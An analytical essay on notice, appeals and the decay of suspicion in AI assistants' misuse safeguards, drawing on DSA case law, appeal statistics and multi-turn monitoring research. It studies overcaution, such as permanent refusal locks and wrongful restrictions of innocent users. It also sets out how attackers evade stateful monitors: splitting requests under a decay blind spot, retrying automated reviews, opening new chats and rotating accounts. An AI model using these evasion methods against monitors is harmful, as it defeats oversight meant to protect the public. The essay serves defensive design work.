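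In October 2023, X (formerly Twitter) restricted the account of the Dutch legal academic Danny Mekić without telling him, which Reddit had wanted to avoid doing to its human users. He had posted about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material, and X's automated system connected the post with child abuse. His posts disappeared from search results and from the feeds of people who didn't follow him. He found out from other users, wrote to the company and got a standard reply. Three months later, a letter from X's lawyers identified the post and acknowledged that it had broken no rule.

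Mekić sued without a lawyer, through a small-claims procedure. In *Mekić v X*, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) awarded him $1.87, about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription, because X had not fully delivered the service he paid for. The judge also found that X had broken its legal duty to give him reasons, but didn't formally declare this because Mekić had learned the reasons by then. The court also ordered X to give him a working contact point or pay €100 for each day of delay.

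X had argued that it couldn't be expected to explain itself at its scale, and the judge replied that the law demands more of large platforms. Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that the law has no general exception for cost, or for the risk that giving reasons will help people get around moderation. He considers both worries mostly theoretical so far. He notes that Mekić could prove the restriction by searching for his own account, while a quiet demotion in recommendations is harder to prove. It would be even harder to prove that an assistant had weakened an answer.

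In a separate case about Mekić's personal data, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined X's concern that people would evade its systems. X had handed over its internal moderation notes with large parts blacked out. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the court reviewed the complete notes section by section. It found that a general risk of evasion did not justify secrecy and that X had mostly failed to show a concrete one. X could withhold the exact times of automated actions, which could show bot operators how fast its systems react, but it had to give the day. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* dates the ruling to April 14, 2026.

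An AI company could apply the same test to its notices. It would have to identify the detail that helps an attacker, such as the phrase that set off a classifier, and withhold only that.

### Reasons and complaints in EU law

Mekić's right to reasons came from Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries. In the adopted text, which the Council of the European Union published, Article 17 applies to hosting services, meaning services that store information for their users. When such a service restricts a user because something he provided is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give him a clear and specific statement of reasons by the time the restriction starts. The duty covers removing or demoting a post, and also suspending an account or part of the service. The statement must include:

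- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts
- the facts behind the decision
- any part that automated systems played
- the law or the contract term at issue
- how to contest the decision

Article 20 adds a right to complain, but only against online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and it can't use software alone to decide them. A user who loses can go to an independent body, but its ruling doesn't bind the platform.

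The duty to give reasons has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as spam from bots and fake accounts. Reddit made much the same distinction. Someone who probes an assistant for help with a weapon isn't spreading commercial content, so the exception wouldn't cover him. Legislators defined the exception by the kind of content and gave companies no general exemption for users they suspect of bad intentions.

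A right to complain does little for users who aren't told the reasons for a decision. In a complaint about YouTube, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, argues that users who get too little information can hardly argue against a mistaken decision. In October 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest services, provisionally found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals didn't let users add explanations or evidence. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 6 percent of their global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

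### Does the Act cover chat assistants?

Parts of the Act already apply to ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether the right to reasons does. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine. OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's wider risks, including risks to fundamental rights, by January 2027. The general duties of search engines already apply, including providing a usable contact point and terms that explain the service's restrictions and the algorithms behind them.

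Being a search engine doesn't by itself bring ChatGPT under Articles 17 and 20. Article 17 applies only if ChatGPT is also a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is one because it stores what users type, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree about how to classify even ordinary search engines. Article 20 applies only if ChatGPT is also an online platform. Under the definition reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, an online platform stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request. OpenAI's public catalog of customized versions of ChatGPT seems to do that, but an ordinary private chat doesn't.

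In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider the chat function's position unsettled. The designation rests on web search, which is only part of what people use ChatGPT for, and the Commission doesn't appear to have separated the product's functions. OpenAI takes a fairly broad view in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which lists ChatGPT itself among the services covered and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20.

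Even if Article 17 applies to chats, it may not cover many defensive states. It covers restrictions that a company imposes because the user's information is illegal or breaks the company's terms. OpenAI says an additional safety check doesn't by itself mean a user has broken its rules, so the check could fall outside Article 17. The article's wording fits a closed account much better than a weaker answer or a switch to another model.

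### How often appeals succeed

Appeals to social media companies and online shops often succeed. Platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them directly, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Those platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome, with rates ranging from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN. At the blogging site Tumblr, Automattic reversed its decisions in 47 percent of the user appeals it decided, excluding duplicates.

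Independent bodies side with users even more often. They overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the Commission, and in 85.5 percent of the 7,770 they decided in the second half, according to Maynard. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it reviewed up to August 2025. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports that the Centre complained that platforms cooperated inconsistently, so some of its rulings may reflect a platform's failure to reply more than an error in the original decision.

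None of these figures is an error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a share w of all restrictions is wrong. A share a of the wrongly restricted users appeals, and a share b of the rightly restricted ones. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the share of appeals that succeed is

wa / (wa + b(1 − w))

Two very different companies can then report almost the same result.

| Restrictions that are wrong | Wrongly restricted users who appeal | Rightly restricted users who appeal | Appeals that succeed |
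|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent | 53 percent |
| 80 percent | 1 percent | 4 percent | 50 percent |

Most people with a good case complain at the first company, while nearly all such people at the second give up. The selection is even stronger at the independent bodies, which received about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

The number of reversals is more informative than the rate. In six months, platforms reversed about 17.7 million decisions after someone complained. If every platform had hidden its restrictions, as X did with Mekić, far fewer people would have known there was anything to complain about. The reversals are good evidence that notice and appeal together correct many mistakes, though they don't show how many remain.

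Some people also abuse the appeals process. Maynard counts about 1.65 million suspensions for filing manifestly unfounded complaints, 92 percent of them at YouTube. The Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently file such complaints, then temporarily stop processing their complaints.

A moderator can usually judge an appeal by looking at the post. Similarly, someone reviewing a conversation with an assistant can see from the text that a classifier confused a computer virus with a biological one. But the conversation doesn't show whether the engineer who asked about reset links meant to write a test or take over accounts. High reversal rates on social media are therefore better evidence that appeals would correct misread requests than that they would correct mistaken suspicions about intent.

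### Do explanations change what people do next?

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), by Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert, examines a sample of 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove many posts and explain only some of the removals. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for companies with too many users to write to each one by hand. But the moderators chose which removals to explain, and they may have favored users who seemed willing to learn.

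In the same year, Jhaver and other colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had recently been removed (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*). Only 18 percent agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent didn't understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to expect to post again.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), a later study of Facebook by Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West, comes closer to an experiment. It used 412 million comments and compared those that scored just above the threshold at which software intervened with those just below it. Deleting a comment reduced both how much its author commented and how often they broke the rules later, and the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer. The effects of hiding a comment were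 small and could have been due to chance. Deletion may have had more effect because authors are more likely to notice it, but it is also the harsher measure.

Explanations may influence onlookers too. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2024), Jhaver, Himanshu Rathi and Koustuv Saha found that people who saw explanations for why other users' posts were removed on two large Reddit forums later posted more than similar people who hadn't. An assistant's notice has no onlookers because the chat is private, so the nearest substitute is a public list of blocked subjects, like the one Anthropic publishes for Claude Fable.

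These results don't apply easily to assistants. On Reddit, a drop in removals usually means that people have learned to label their posts correctly or stopped insulting each other, which is all the moderators want. If an assistant's notices led to fewer flags, innocent users might have learned to describe their work more clearly, or attackers might have learned to hide what they were doing. To find out which had happened, a company would have to check what the assistant's later answers contained.

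Being able to appeal may also do little to change how people feel about a decision. In a 2020 online experiment, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation, and none made the decisions seem fairer than having no appeal. So an appeal process that rarely changes anything can't be justified by saying that users at least feel heard.

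### How users can contest an assistant's suspicion

Users of ChatGPT have several ways to respond to a restriction, and most of them can't change the answer they are waiting for.

| Route | What the user provides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | A thumbs-down | Future behavior of the safeguard |
| Support request | Details of the blocked request | Repeated mistaken blocks, if staff act on the request |
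| Appeal | An email, with any new information | A penalty such as a restricted or closed account |
| Age check | A selfie or an identity document | Settings meant for teenagers |
| Trusted access | Proof of identity and a professional reason | Limits on a whole subject |

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT* suggests a quicker remedy first, which is to make a narrower request. It advises people doing security work to focus on preventing or fixing a problem and to leave out unnecessary detail about attacks. This will often help the engineer. OpenAI warns that rewording doesn't change whether a request is allowed, but an attacker can follow the same advice.

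Appeals are meant for more serious measures. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company "may" notify users of an enforcement action and explain it, and may reassess the action if they object. OpenAI promises to reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. Where Article 17 applies, OpenAI must notify users. Its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes two other useful protections. An automated system warns users whose violations could lead to account closure, and a person reviews appeals against closures.

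Reaching a person may still be difficult. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat window as the contact point for European users and also gives a phone number. The Act doesn't allow a contact point to rely only on automated tools, so compliance may depend on whether a person answers the phone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* is discouraging, but the group was reporting harmful answers, not appealing against restrictions.

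ChatGPT's age check comes closest to an ideal appeal. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the hours when it is active. An adult whom the system misclassifies as under 18 can confirm their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, and get the normal settings back. A document can settle how old a user is, but not whether the man who threatened his neighbor's dog was only venting.

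### What an explanation proves

The user can also appeal to the assistant. OpenAI's model may not ask about intent, but the engineer can volunteer that she is writing a test. Her statement is evidence only if honest users are more likely to make it than attackers.

The detector in the earlier example flagged 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, so 8.3 percent of the flagged users were malicious. If 90 percent of the innocent users and 85 percent of the attackers offered a harmless explanation, about 900 innocent users and 77 attackers would do so, and the malicious share of that group would be only slightly lower, at 7.8 percent. Once attackers learn that explanations work, all of them will give one. The malicious share among users who explain will then rise to 9.1 percent, slightly higher than if nobody had been asked.

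In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed that a qualification can distinguish good workers from bad ones, even if it teaches them nothing, as long as bad workers find it harder to get. An attacker can type "I'm writing a test" as easily as the engineer can, so the claim doesn't help the assistant tell them apart.

An identity check is harder for an attacker, who has to give up his anonymity or obtain somebody else's documents. Suppose 60 percent of the innocent users pass the check and only 5 percent of the attackers do. The check then clears 600 innocent people and four or five attackers, so less than 1 percent of the cleared group is malicious. No explanation could give nearly as strong a result. Still, the check proves a name or a profession, not an intention, so a real security engineer could pass it and then rob her employer.

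An explanation can be useful even if the assistant doesn't believe it, because it shows what kind of help would be enough. If the man with the garden writes that he has a puppy, the assistant can give him a list of border plants that are safe for dogs. That list would be no use to a poisoner, so the assistant doesn't have to decide whether the man is telling the truth. Answering this way could also reduce the risk, raised by Zheng and colleagues' experiment, that an explanation draws out a harmful answer.

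### What verification costs

People who don't pass an identity check can end up worse off than before. In the same example, 400 innocent users and about 85 attackers remain uncleared, so the malicious share of that group is 18 percent, more than twice the original share. A company that looked only at this figure would have a reason to treat the whole group more strictly, even though the innocent users simply lacked a document or declined to show it.

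OpenAI's program for cybersecurity defenders shows how much a company may ask for. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires additional identification and information about professional use. Individual members must pass a government ID check, and since September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without a passkey return to the ordinary level of access. Unlike the ID check, the passkey protects against an attacker taking over the account of someone OpenAI has already approved.

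These requirements suit an employee of a large security firm. A student, a hobbyist who looks for flaws in open-source software, or a freelancer may have an equally honest purpose but less evidence of it. Nationality can matter too. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would need photo ID from "permitted countries" to pass a separate check for organizations that wanted OpenAI's latest models.

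Verification also links a person's name to conversations that may be very private, and somebody has to handle, and perhaps store, the documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had used such photos to review appeals about age, so people risked identity theft by sending in their passports and driving licenses to correct a mistake. A company can reduce this risk by having a specialist firm confirm one fact, such as "over 18" or "licensed physician", and then delete the document, though users have to trust that the firm does so.

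Approved members may still get unexpected safety messages, which OpenAI lists in its troubleshooting guide for them. OpenAI also doesn't expect the program to prevent all misuse. Verification is therefore a reason to relax a safeguard for someone but a poor reason to remove it.

### Can an appeal help within one conversation?

The engineer wants to deploy her code this afternoon. Few of the remedies are fast enough.

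| Remedy | Time |
|---|---|
| Rewording the request or adding an explanation | About a minute |
| OpenAI's target for reviewing appeals in the UK | 10 business days |
| A ruling by an independent body under the Digital Services Act | Up to 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases |
| X's explanation to Mekić | Three months |
| The judgment in *Mekić v X* | Almost nine months after the restriction |

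On the page that gives the UK target, OpenAI warns that complex reports may take longer. Even two weeks is too long for someone who needs an answer today. She will have deployed the code or found other help by the time a reviewer agrees that her question was innocent.

Only an automated review could be quick enough. The product could offer a button that sends the flagged request, the surrounding conversation and the user's explanation to a stronger classifier. If that classifier cleared 90 percent of the innocent users and 5 percent of the attackers, it would help 900 of the 1,000 innocent users in the example and let through four or five of the 90 attackers. OpenAI's additional safety checks already work somewhat like this, except that they run before the user sees a refusal and don't let the user explain the request.

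An attacker would also press the button, repeatedly. If each review independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing him, he has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one request through in 20 tries. A limit of one or two reviews a day would slow him down and rarely inconvenience the engineer, though people who are flagged often would need trusted access instead. Where Article 20 applies, the automated review could precede an appeal to qualified staff but couldn't replace it.

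Slow appeals are still worth having when a restriction lasts. OpenAI can block a user's identifier from all further requests to its GPT-5 models in the API after a clear violation, and someone blocked by mistake would rather wait ten days for a correction than stay blocked. A human reviewer can also remove a wrong flag from an account before it counts against the next request. But a restriction that ends with the conversation will be gone before anyone reads the appeal. The notice itself helps the engineer more, because she can act on it this afternoon.

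## Whether suspicion should fade during a conversation

A mistaken suspicion can fade without the user having to contest it if the assistant gives evidence less weight as it ages. Suppose the man who threatened his neighbor's dog has since sent thirty messages about roses and compost. If the threat still counts as much as it did at first, he may get a worse answer about toxic plants for the rest of the chat. But if it stops counting after two messages, a poisoner can escape suspicion by briefly changing the subject.

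### A running total and a decaying score

Suppose a classifier scores the risk of each turn, meaning a user's message and the assistant's reply, and the product restricts the conversation when an overall score reaches 1. The simplest overall score is a running total, which adds each new turn's risk to the sum of all earlier ones and never falls. The alternative is a decaying score,

S(t) = λS(t − 1) + x(t)

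where x(t) is the new turn's risk and λ is the share of the old score that survives each turn. If λ is 0.8, the old score shrinks by a fifth before the product adds the new risk. If λ is 1, the formula gives the running total.

An attacker might split a forbidden request into pieces that score 0.18 each, while an innocent user's questions about medicines might score 0.06 each.

| Turn | Attacker, total | Attacker, decaying | Innocent user, total | Innocent user, decaying |
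|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 17 | 3.06 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 5.40 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.30 |

The total restricts the attacker at turn 6, but also the innocent user at turn 17. The decaying score restricts neither of them, and levels off at 0.9 for the attacker.

Raising the alarm level only delays the mistake. With the alarm at 3, the innocent user would get to turn 50, but the attacker would get to turn 17, and anyone whose messages score above zero eventually reaches any level. The total partly measures how long a person has been talking. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) found a similar flaw in an existing set of test conversations. Every attack had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so a program could tell them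 apart perfectly just by counting messages. The paper's main tests used attacks and harmless conversations of equal length, built for the study.

### The blind spot

If every turn has the same risk x, the decaying score after t turns is

x(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹) = x(1 − λᵗ) / (1 − λ)

As the conversation goes on, λᵗ shrinks towards zero, so the score rises towards x/(1 − λ) without reaching it. If the alarm level is A, steady risk below (1 − λ)A never sets off the alarm, however long it continues. In the example, (1 − λ)A is 0.2, so an attacker who keeps every message at 0.19 can send a thousand messages without setting off the alarm.

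A slower decay shrinks the blind spot but prolongs the effect of one bad message. The last column of the table shows how many zero-risk turns it takes for a score of 1.2 to fall below 0.3.

| λ | Steady risk that never sets off the alarm | Attacker at 0.18 | Innocent user at 0.06 | Quiet turns after a score of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Never caught | Never restricted | 3 |
| 0.8 | Below 0.2 | Never caught | Never restricted | 7 |
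| 0.9 | Below 0.1 | Caught at turn 8 | Never restricted | 14 |
| 0.95 | Below 0.05 | Caught at turn 7 | Restricted at turn 35 | 28 |
| 1 (running total) | None | Caught at turn 6 | Restricted at turn 17 | Never falls |

A λ of 0.9 separates these two people, but to choose it the company would have to know their typical scores in advance, and an attacker who suspected the rule could slow down to 0.09 a message. It also wouldn't help the security engineer, whose ordinary work may score 0.18 a message, because no λ can separate two people with the same scores.

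An attacker may lose little by working in small pieces if he adapts them as he goes. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a weak model divided up a dozen security exercises and passed the pieces to GPT-5.2. The weak model solved 64 percent of the exercises this way when it adapted the pieces turn by turn, but only 28 percent when it fixed them in advance. GPT-5.2 solved 44 percent when it got the whole exercise at once.

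### When to lift the restriction

Suppose one alarming message raises a user's score to 1.2, and a restriction applies only while the score is at least 1. A single harmless turn would lower the score to 0.96 and end the restriction. If a user's messages alternated between risks of 0.4 and zero, the score would eventually alternate between 1.11 and 0.89, and the restriction would switch on and off with every message. This would confuse an innocent user and show an attacker which messages raised the score.

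Engineers avoid such flicker by using separate levels for switching on and off. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21. Similarly, a product could begin a restriction when the score reaches an alarm level of 1 and end it only when the score falls below a release level of 0.3. After the spike to 1.2, the score would be 0.31 after six quiet turns and 0.25 after the seventh, when the restriction would end.

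But those seven turns must carry no risk at all. The innocent user's ordinary questions score 0.06 each, so her score sinks towards 0.3 but never falls below it. One bad message would restrict her for the rest of the conversation, even with a decaying score. A release level of 0.4 would end the restriction after ten turns. The company therefore has to set the release level above the point where a typical innocent user's score settles, which is higher for people in medicine or security.

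Harmless messages, like an explanation, are evidence of innocence only if attackers are less likely to send them. The detector described earlier flagged 90 attackers and 1,000 innocent users. If an innocent user's next message is harmless 98 percent of the time and an attacker's 70 percent, about 868 of the innocent users and seven of the attackers would send seven harmless messages in a row. If the assistant dropped its suspicion at that point, fewer than 1 percent of the users it cleared would be attackers, compared with 8 percent of those flagged. But if all 90 attackers knew the rule and sent seven harmless messages on purpose, 9 percent of the users cleared would be attackers.

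### What tests of these defenses found

Memory of earlier turns helps a detector. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors that read a whole conversation with monitors that read one message at a time. All nine models that ran both versions were better at finding attacks split across messages when they read the whole conversation. With Google's Gemma, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation rose from 91 to 96 percent.

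The whole-conversation monitors were much worse at telling successful attacks from matched conversations in which the assistant apparently refused. They also flagged 82 to 99 percent of the refused conversations, and most monitors rated the refusal itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10 for risk. Such a flag may be right if the user was attempting harm. But if the assistant refused an innocent request by mistake, its refusal becomes evidence against the user and makes another mistake more likely. A product that adds up risk should not count the assistant's own refusals.

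*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) studies simple filters that look for suspicious phrases without running another language model. Corll proves that a weighted average of the turns' scores has a blind spot much like that of a decaying score. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so a conversation in which every turn scores 0.5 never reaches an alarm level of 0.7. His replacement takes the highest score, adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious, and adds points for patterns such as repeated attempts. It caught 90.8 percent of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 10,066 harmless conversations.

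Corll had assembled the attack conversations from known suspicious phrases. The filter caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous language. If only 100 conversations in a million were malicious, fewer than 1 percent of the filter's flags would be correct.

Corll's score fades unevenly because harmless messages lower the share of suspicious messages but not the highest score any message has received. If the first of two messages scores 0.5 and the second scores 0, the result is 0.725 and the filter blocks the conversation. A third message that scores 0 brings the result down to 0.65, below the threshold for blocking. But if one message scores 0.7 or more, no number of harmless messages can lift the block.

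*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing decay. Its detector uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds each turn's risk to a running total and subtracts a fixed amount, roughly what a harmless turn would add. The total never goes below zero. In the example, subtracting 0.1 a turn would keep the innocent user at zero and catch the attacker at turn 13. But the detector would miss any steady risk of up to 0.1 a turn, whatever the alarm level.

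On the main set of test conversations, the full detector caught 88.7 percent of attacks and raised false alarms in 7.9 percent of harmless conversations. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8 percent but raised false alarms in 13.8 percent. The harmless conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary use.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decay, because removing CUSUM removes both the adding and the subtracting. A cleaner test would keep the adding and remove only the subtracting. The conversations also averaged about five turns, too few for suspicion to build up and fade.

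Yan and colleagues measured how many turns the alarm came before a harmful reply. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) also rewards early alarms, and its detector raises one the first time the risk crosses a threshold. Neither measure rewards a detector for ending a false alarm, so a detector could score well on both while keeping every innocent person it flags under restriction.

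In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) rule out letting suspicion fade. Their defense decides whether to refuse a message by combining the message's risk with judgments about the conversation so far and the assistant's last reply. Once it refuses one message, it refuses every later one without evaluating it. They argue that later messages are probably part of the same attack, and that evaluating them would only give the attacker more chances. They accept that this makes it harder to recover from a mistaken refusal, and intend the design for settings where security comes first.

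The defense cut the success rate of two kinds of multi-turn jailbreak on two small open models from 73–100 percent to 0.2–4 percent. More than 70 percent of the attacks became detectable only at the second turn or later, which is good evidence for keeping some memory.

The harm to innocent users looks small in the reported results. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, rose from 9.6 to 12.4 percent on one model and from 16 to 18.8 percent on the other. But the test set consists of single requests, so these figures don't measure the effect of the permanent lock. If each message from an innocent user had an independent 1 percent chance of being mistakenly refused, the lock would have shut 39 percent of such users out of the rest of their conversations by turn 50, whereas without it they would lose an average of one answer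 in a hundred.

### Information that the user already has

An assistant's suspicion about a user's intentions can reasonably fade, but the user keeps any information he has received. If the assistant has explained six of the ten steps in making a weapon and then talks about football for an hour, the user still has the six steps. A running total of the information given therefore suits this case better than a suspicion score that decays over time.

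In the November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model to judge "the cumulative output of the conversation rather than each turn in isolation" when weapons are involved. Claude should stop if the conversation adds up to a weapon design or an attack plan, even if each step seemed small.

Keeping a total of the dangerous information already given is also fairer to innocent users than keeping a total of suspicion. Only answers that could be combined into the same dangerous result count towards it, so a long conversation doesn't by itself bring anyone closer to the limit. The assistant can also give an accurate notice that makes no claim about the user, such as "Together with my earlier answers, this would amount to a weapon design."

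In the engineer's case, however, the combined answers give little evidence of whether she is an attacker. She asked for a full list of flaws in her own code, and an attacker could want the same list.

### How long restrictions last in current products

Companies rarely describe their rules as decay, but each of these restrictions has some point at which it ends.

| Restriction | What normally ends it |
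|---|---|
| Claude's extra caution after a child-safety refusal | A new conversation |
| Claude Fable 5.1's refusal of a request for song lyrics | A new conversation |
| Fallback from Claude Fable to an Opus model | The user switches back, or starts a new conversation |
| Enhanced safety filters on a Claude account | A period with no or few violations |
| Extra safety checks on a ChatGPT and Codex account | A temporary period, which new risky activity can extend |
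| Loss of access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models in the API | Seven days, or sooner through support |

Claude's child-safety rule is the strictest of the rules that last for a whole conversation. Once Claude refuses a request on child-safety grounds, it must treat every later request with "extreme caution" and refuse any that could help someone groom or harm a child. The rule was in the April 2026 prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7 and was still in the November prompt for Opus 5. If Claude wrongly refuses a teacher once, it may therefore be wary when she later asks about sleeping arrangements for a school trip. The severity of the possible harm is a good reason to accept such mistakes, but she would need to know that starting a new chat might help.

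The rule on lyrics is narrower. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that once it has declined to reproduce a song, it should keep declining "narrower or reworded versions" of the request for the rest of the conversation. Unrelated requests are unaffected. The rule appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts this is a coincidence. If he is right, the rule has more to do with copyright than with distrust of the user. It still has a practical purpose, since someone could otherwise collect a whole song one line at a time.

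An assistant may also stay cautious out of concern for the user. If someone shows signs of disordered eating, the same prompt tells Claude to give no precise diet or exercise figures anywhere else in the conversation. Twenty harmless messages are weak evidence that an eating disorder has gone away, so a decaying score would be a poor guide here.

None of these three rules tells Claude to relax before the conversation ends. But in the November prompt's passage on weapons, Anthropic writes that an emotional appeal should not reverse "a correct earlier refusal", which leaves room to reverse an incorrect one.

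A fallback works differently because the user can undo it. But Anthropic warns that Claude may fall back again if the user returns to Fable while the original request is still in the conversation. Quiet turns don't help, because the classifier checks the same text every time. If a product added each repeated flag to a decaying score, a single message worth 1.2 would push the score towards 6 instead of letting it fade. Counting each piece of text only once, as with saved memories, would prevent this.

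Anthropic also has a rule for whole accounts. Under *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make its detection more sensitive for people who repeatedly violate its policies, and may remove these enhanced filters after a period of "no or few violations". Accepting a few violations is sensible because an innocent person whose work resembles misuse may never have a period with none, which is also why a release level shouldn't be too low.

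More sensitive filters can also produce the flags that keep them in place. Suppose a biologist normally gets one mistaken flag a month, and the more sensitive filters raise this to five. If the company treats each flag as a violation and lifts these filters only after a month with no more than two, it may never lift them, even though her behavior hasn't changed. The company could avoid this by counting only messages that the normal filters would have flagged, or that a person has confirmed as violations.

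OpenAI lifts the extra checks on an account only after a temporary period has ended and recent activity no longer meets the criteria that triggered them. New risky activity can extend the period, so OpenAI gives no single duration. A thumbs-down on a mistaken block doesn't lift the checks immediately. For the engineer, whose normal work the system classifies as risky, the checks could last as long as the project.

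The API has a simpler limit. When OpenAI withdraws access to its specialized models over suspicious cybersecurity activity, the restriction lasts seven days unless support restores access earlier. A fixed period doesn't depend on how strong the evidence was, but it ends a mistaken restriction even if nobody reviews it. Seven days is also shorter than the ten business days OpenAI allows itself for appeals in the UK.

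### What a new chat resets

Suspicion based on the text of a conversation normally disappears when the user starts a new one. In a risk assessment of Claude, Common Sense Media (2026) found that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat could still get detailed information about harmful substances in another. Starting a new chat also bypassed Claude's age checks.

An attacker who knows that suspicion ends with the conversation can open a new chat instead of waiting for a score to decay. Innocent users who don't know they are restricted are the most likely to stay restricted, so they bear much of the burden when suspicion lasts for a whole conversation and the product gives no notice.

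Starting a new chat sets back an attacker who is working in small steps, because he loses the context he has built up and has to supply it again in a form that doesn't look suspicious. If he has saved the answers, though, he can carry on from where he stopped. Any limit on how much the assistant gives out in one conversation also resets, unless the company keeps a record outside the conversation.

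*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers defenses that keep such a record by tracking each user's requests and the answers they receive under a stable account. The company blocks a user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. The paper notes that attackers may respond by rotating accounts. An innocent user probably has only one account, which holds her work and saved memories, so if the company restricts it by mistake, she will find the restriction much harder to escape than an attacker with ten accounts would.

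Whether caution should carry over to a new chat depends on the reason for it. The man's remark about the dog was ambiguous and the possible harm was limited, so the company could drop the suspicion when he closes the chat. There is a stronger case for keeping a lasting record of pieces of a weapon design. Anthropic's weapons rule already applies slightly beyond one conversation, since Claude should stop helping even if a summary of an earlier session shows that it was doing so.

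The suicide case is harder because a record kept across conversations might prevent a death, but it would also store very private information and could affect answers months after a crisis has passed. The record should probably expire after a set time, and the user should be able to see it.

### Does it help attackers to know how long a restriction lasts?

Saying how long a block will last helps an honest firm far more than an attacker. A firm that knows its access will return next Tuesday can warn its customers and decide whether to pay for another provider in the meantime. An attacker who knows that a block lasts seven days can come back on the eighth, but he could also find this out by sending one harmless request a day, or about seven messages in all.

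The wait itself slows the attacker down. If an account must wait a week after each alarm, someone with one account can set off about 52 alarms a year, and someone with 100 accounts can set off about 14 a day. Keeping the length of the wait secret barely changes these numbers, so a company that finds seven days too short should lengthen the wait or make accounts harder to get.

A limit measured in turns is easier to exploit than one measured in time. If the assistant tells an attacker that its caution will ease after seven harmless messages, he can send them in a minute, and an automated program can send them in seconds. Time is therefore a better measure when the restriction is meant to hinder him. It is also a better measure when the concern is anger, since the man with the dog is more likely to have calmed down after a night's sleep than after seven quick messages about compost. OpenAI's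 Model Spec similarly tells its models to allow for the time between messages when they interpret earlier context.

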